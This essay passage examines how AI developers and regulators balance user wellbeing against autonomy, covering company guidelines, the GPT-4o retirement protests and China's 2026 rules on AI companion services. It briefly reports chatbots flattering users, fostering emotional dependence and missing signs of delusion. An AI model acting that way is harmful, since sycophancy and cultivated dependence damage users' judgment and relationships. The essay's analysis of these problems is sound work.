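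Anthropic wants Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, she might not endorse relying on Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives. It also worries about imposing its own idea of what is good for people, and suggests that Claude draw on accumulated human wisdom, according to which flattery and fostering isolation are harmful and moralising is disrespectful.

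The two companies express these priorities differently. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so neither businesses nor users can override some rules. Anthropic also has a few absolute prohibitions, but it leaves the balance between wellbeing and autonomy mostly to Claude's judgment. Judgment can adapt to both the widow and the reckless investor, but it makes the weights harder for outsiders to inspect. Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules.

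These documents are evidence of what the companies intend. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training but that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI likewise says that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to track how well models follow the spec.

There is some direct evidence that OpenAI trains its models to discourage dependence. According to Search Engine Journal, an October 2025 update to the default GPT-5 model trained it to recognise people who treat ChatGPT as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, based on its own tests and reviews by clinicians. That is a large improvement in the replies, but OpenAI would have to follow users to learn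 whether the update made them less dependent.

OpenAI also sets different weights for different ages. Its separate principles for teenagers require extra care with romantic roleplay, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Few people object to paternalism toward children, so the main difficulty is identifying which users are children.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When a company changes a model's personality, it also changes the weights for people who had grown used to the old one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced this 15 days ahead and said that some subscribers had earlier needed more time to move creative work to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and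 three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. Even with the 500 million users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 500,000 people.

Many GPT-4o users were angry, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes their revolt partly to the newer model's colder personality. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. A petition to bring GPT-4o back had almost 21,000 signatures when TechRadar published *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* (2026). Some critics called OpenAI hypocritical for claiming to protect people's mental wellbeing and then leaving many of them sad.

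The protests support the case against paternalism. These users had months to compare GPT-4o with its successor, and many paid to keep it. A preference that lasts for months, and that people defend when they are not using the product, doesn't look like a momentary temptation. On Sugden's view, taking away an option they valued was a loss to them, whatever an expert thinks of their reasons. Any calculation of long-term wellbeing should also count grief as a harm.

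They also support concerns about dependence. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when the model went offline. Users described the chatbot as more than a tool in over 33% of the posts and as a companion in 22%, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If a model makes people dependent by pleasing them, they will protest when it disappears, so their protests aren't evidence that it was good for them.

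Grief also doesn't prove that the attachment was unhealthy, since people grieve for good friends too. Lai's figures describe people who chose to post, and someone who had lost a companion may have had more reason to post than a writer who had lost a useful tool. Following former users for a year would be more informative. The results would support OpenAI's decision if those users were seeing more of their friends and were glad of the change, or the campaigners if they were still lonelier than before.

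### Rules against dependence

Governments can also limit the weights. China has done so more directly than most, through measures on human-like AI services that five government departments issued on 10 April 2026. Chen (2026) confirms in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that they took effect on 15 July.

In the translation by City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, the measures contain two rules that bear on training. Article 8 forbids providers to cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that openly rewarded dependence would break Article 10. One that rewarded return visits could say it was aiming for usefulness, and a regulator would need evidence about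 the users to show otherwise.

Other provisions concern the product. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. They must step in when a user clearly faces a serious financial loss or a threat to her life, and notify her guardian or emergency contact. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The financial rule goes well beyond honest advice, because an adult who knowingly takes a risk may not want her family told.

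According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules apply only to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, educational tools and services that answer factual questions, unless those also provide such interaction. The rules therefore probably wouldn't protect the woman who asks a general assistant about craft boxes. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even for harm to someone's health or life, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

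Xin Yanyan (2026), in a Chinese study comparing China's approach with America's, argues that American rules leave more to the user. Laws in New York and California treat the AI as a neutral tool, let people decide what kind of relationship to have with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China's draft measures, which Xin studied before they were finalized, treat users as vulnerable and call on designers to build in social values. The American approach is less likely to impose a government's idea of a good life, but it does less for somebody who slowly becomes isolated without ever being in crisis.

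Many of these rules rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes research suggesting that such warnings do little. Some users still perceive a chatbot as human after being told that it isn't, and in one analysis sycophancy could lead even a rational, forewarned user into a spiral of delusion. Safety benchmarks mostly list statements that a model shouldn't make, so regulators can't use them to determine whether a service is harming people over months.

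China requires safety assessments when a service launches, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments must cover how long people use the service and how it handles users in extreme distress, but usage time alone can't distinguish benefit from dependence. Providers also need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from conversations. Answers about loneliness or health would often count as sensitive, so a company could train only on those from people who consented, who may not be typical.
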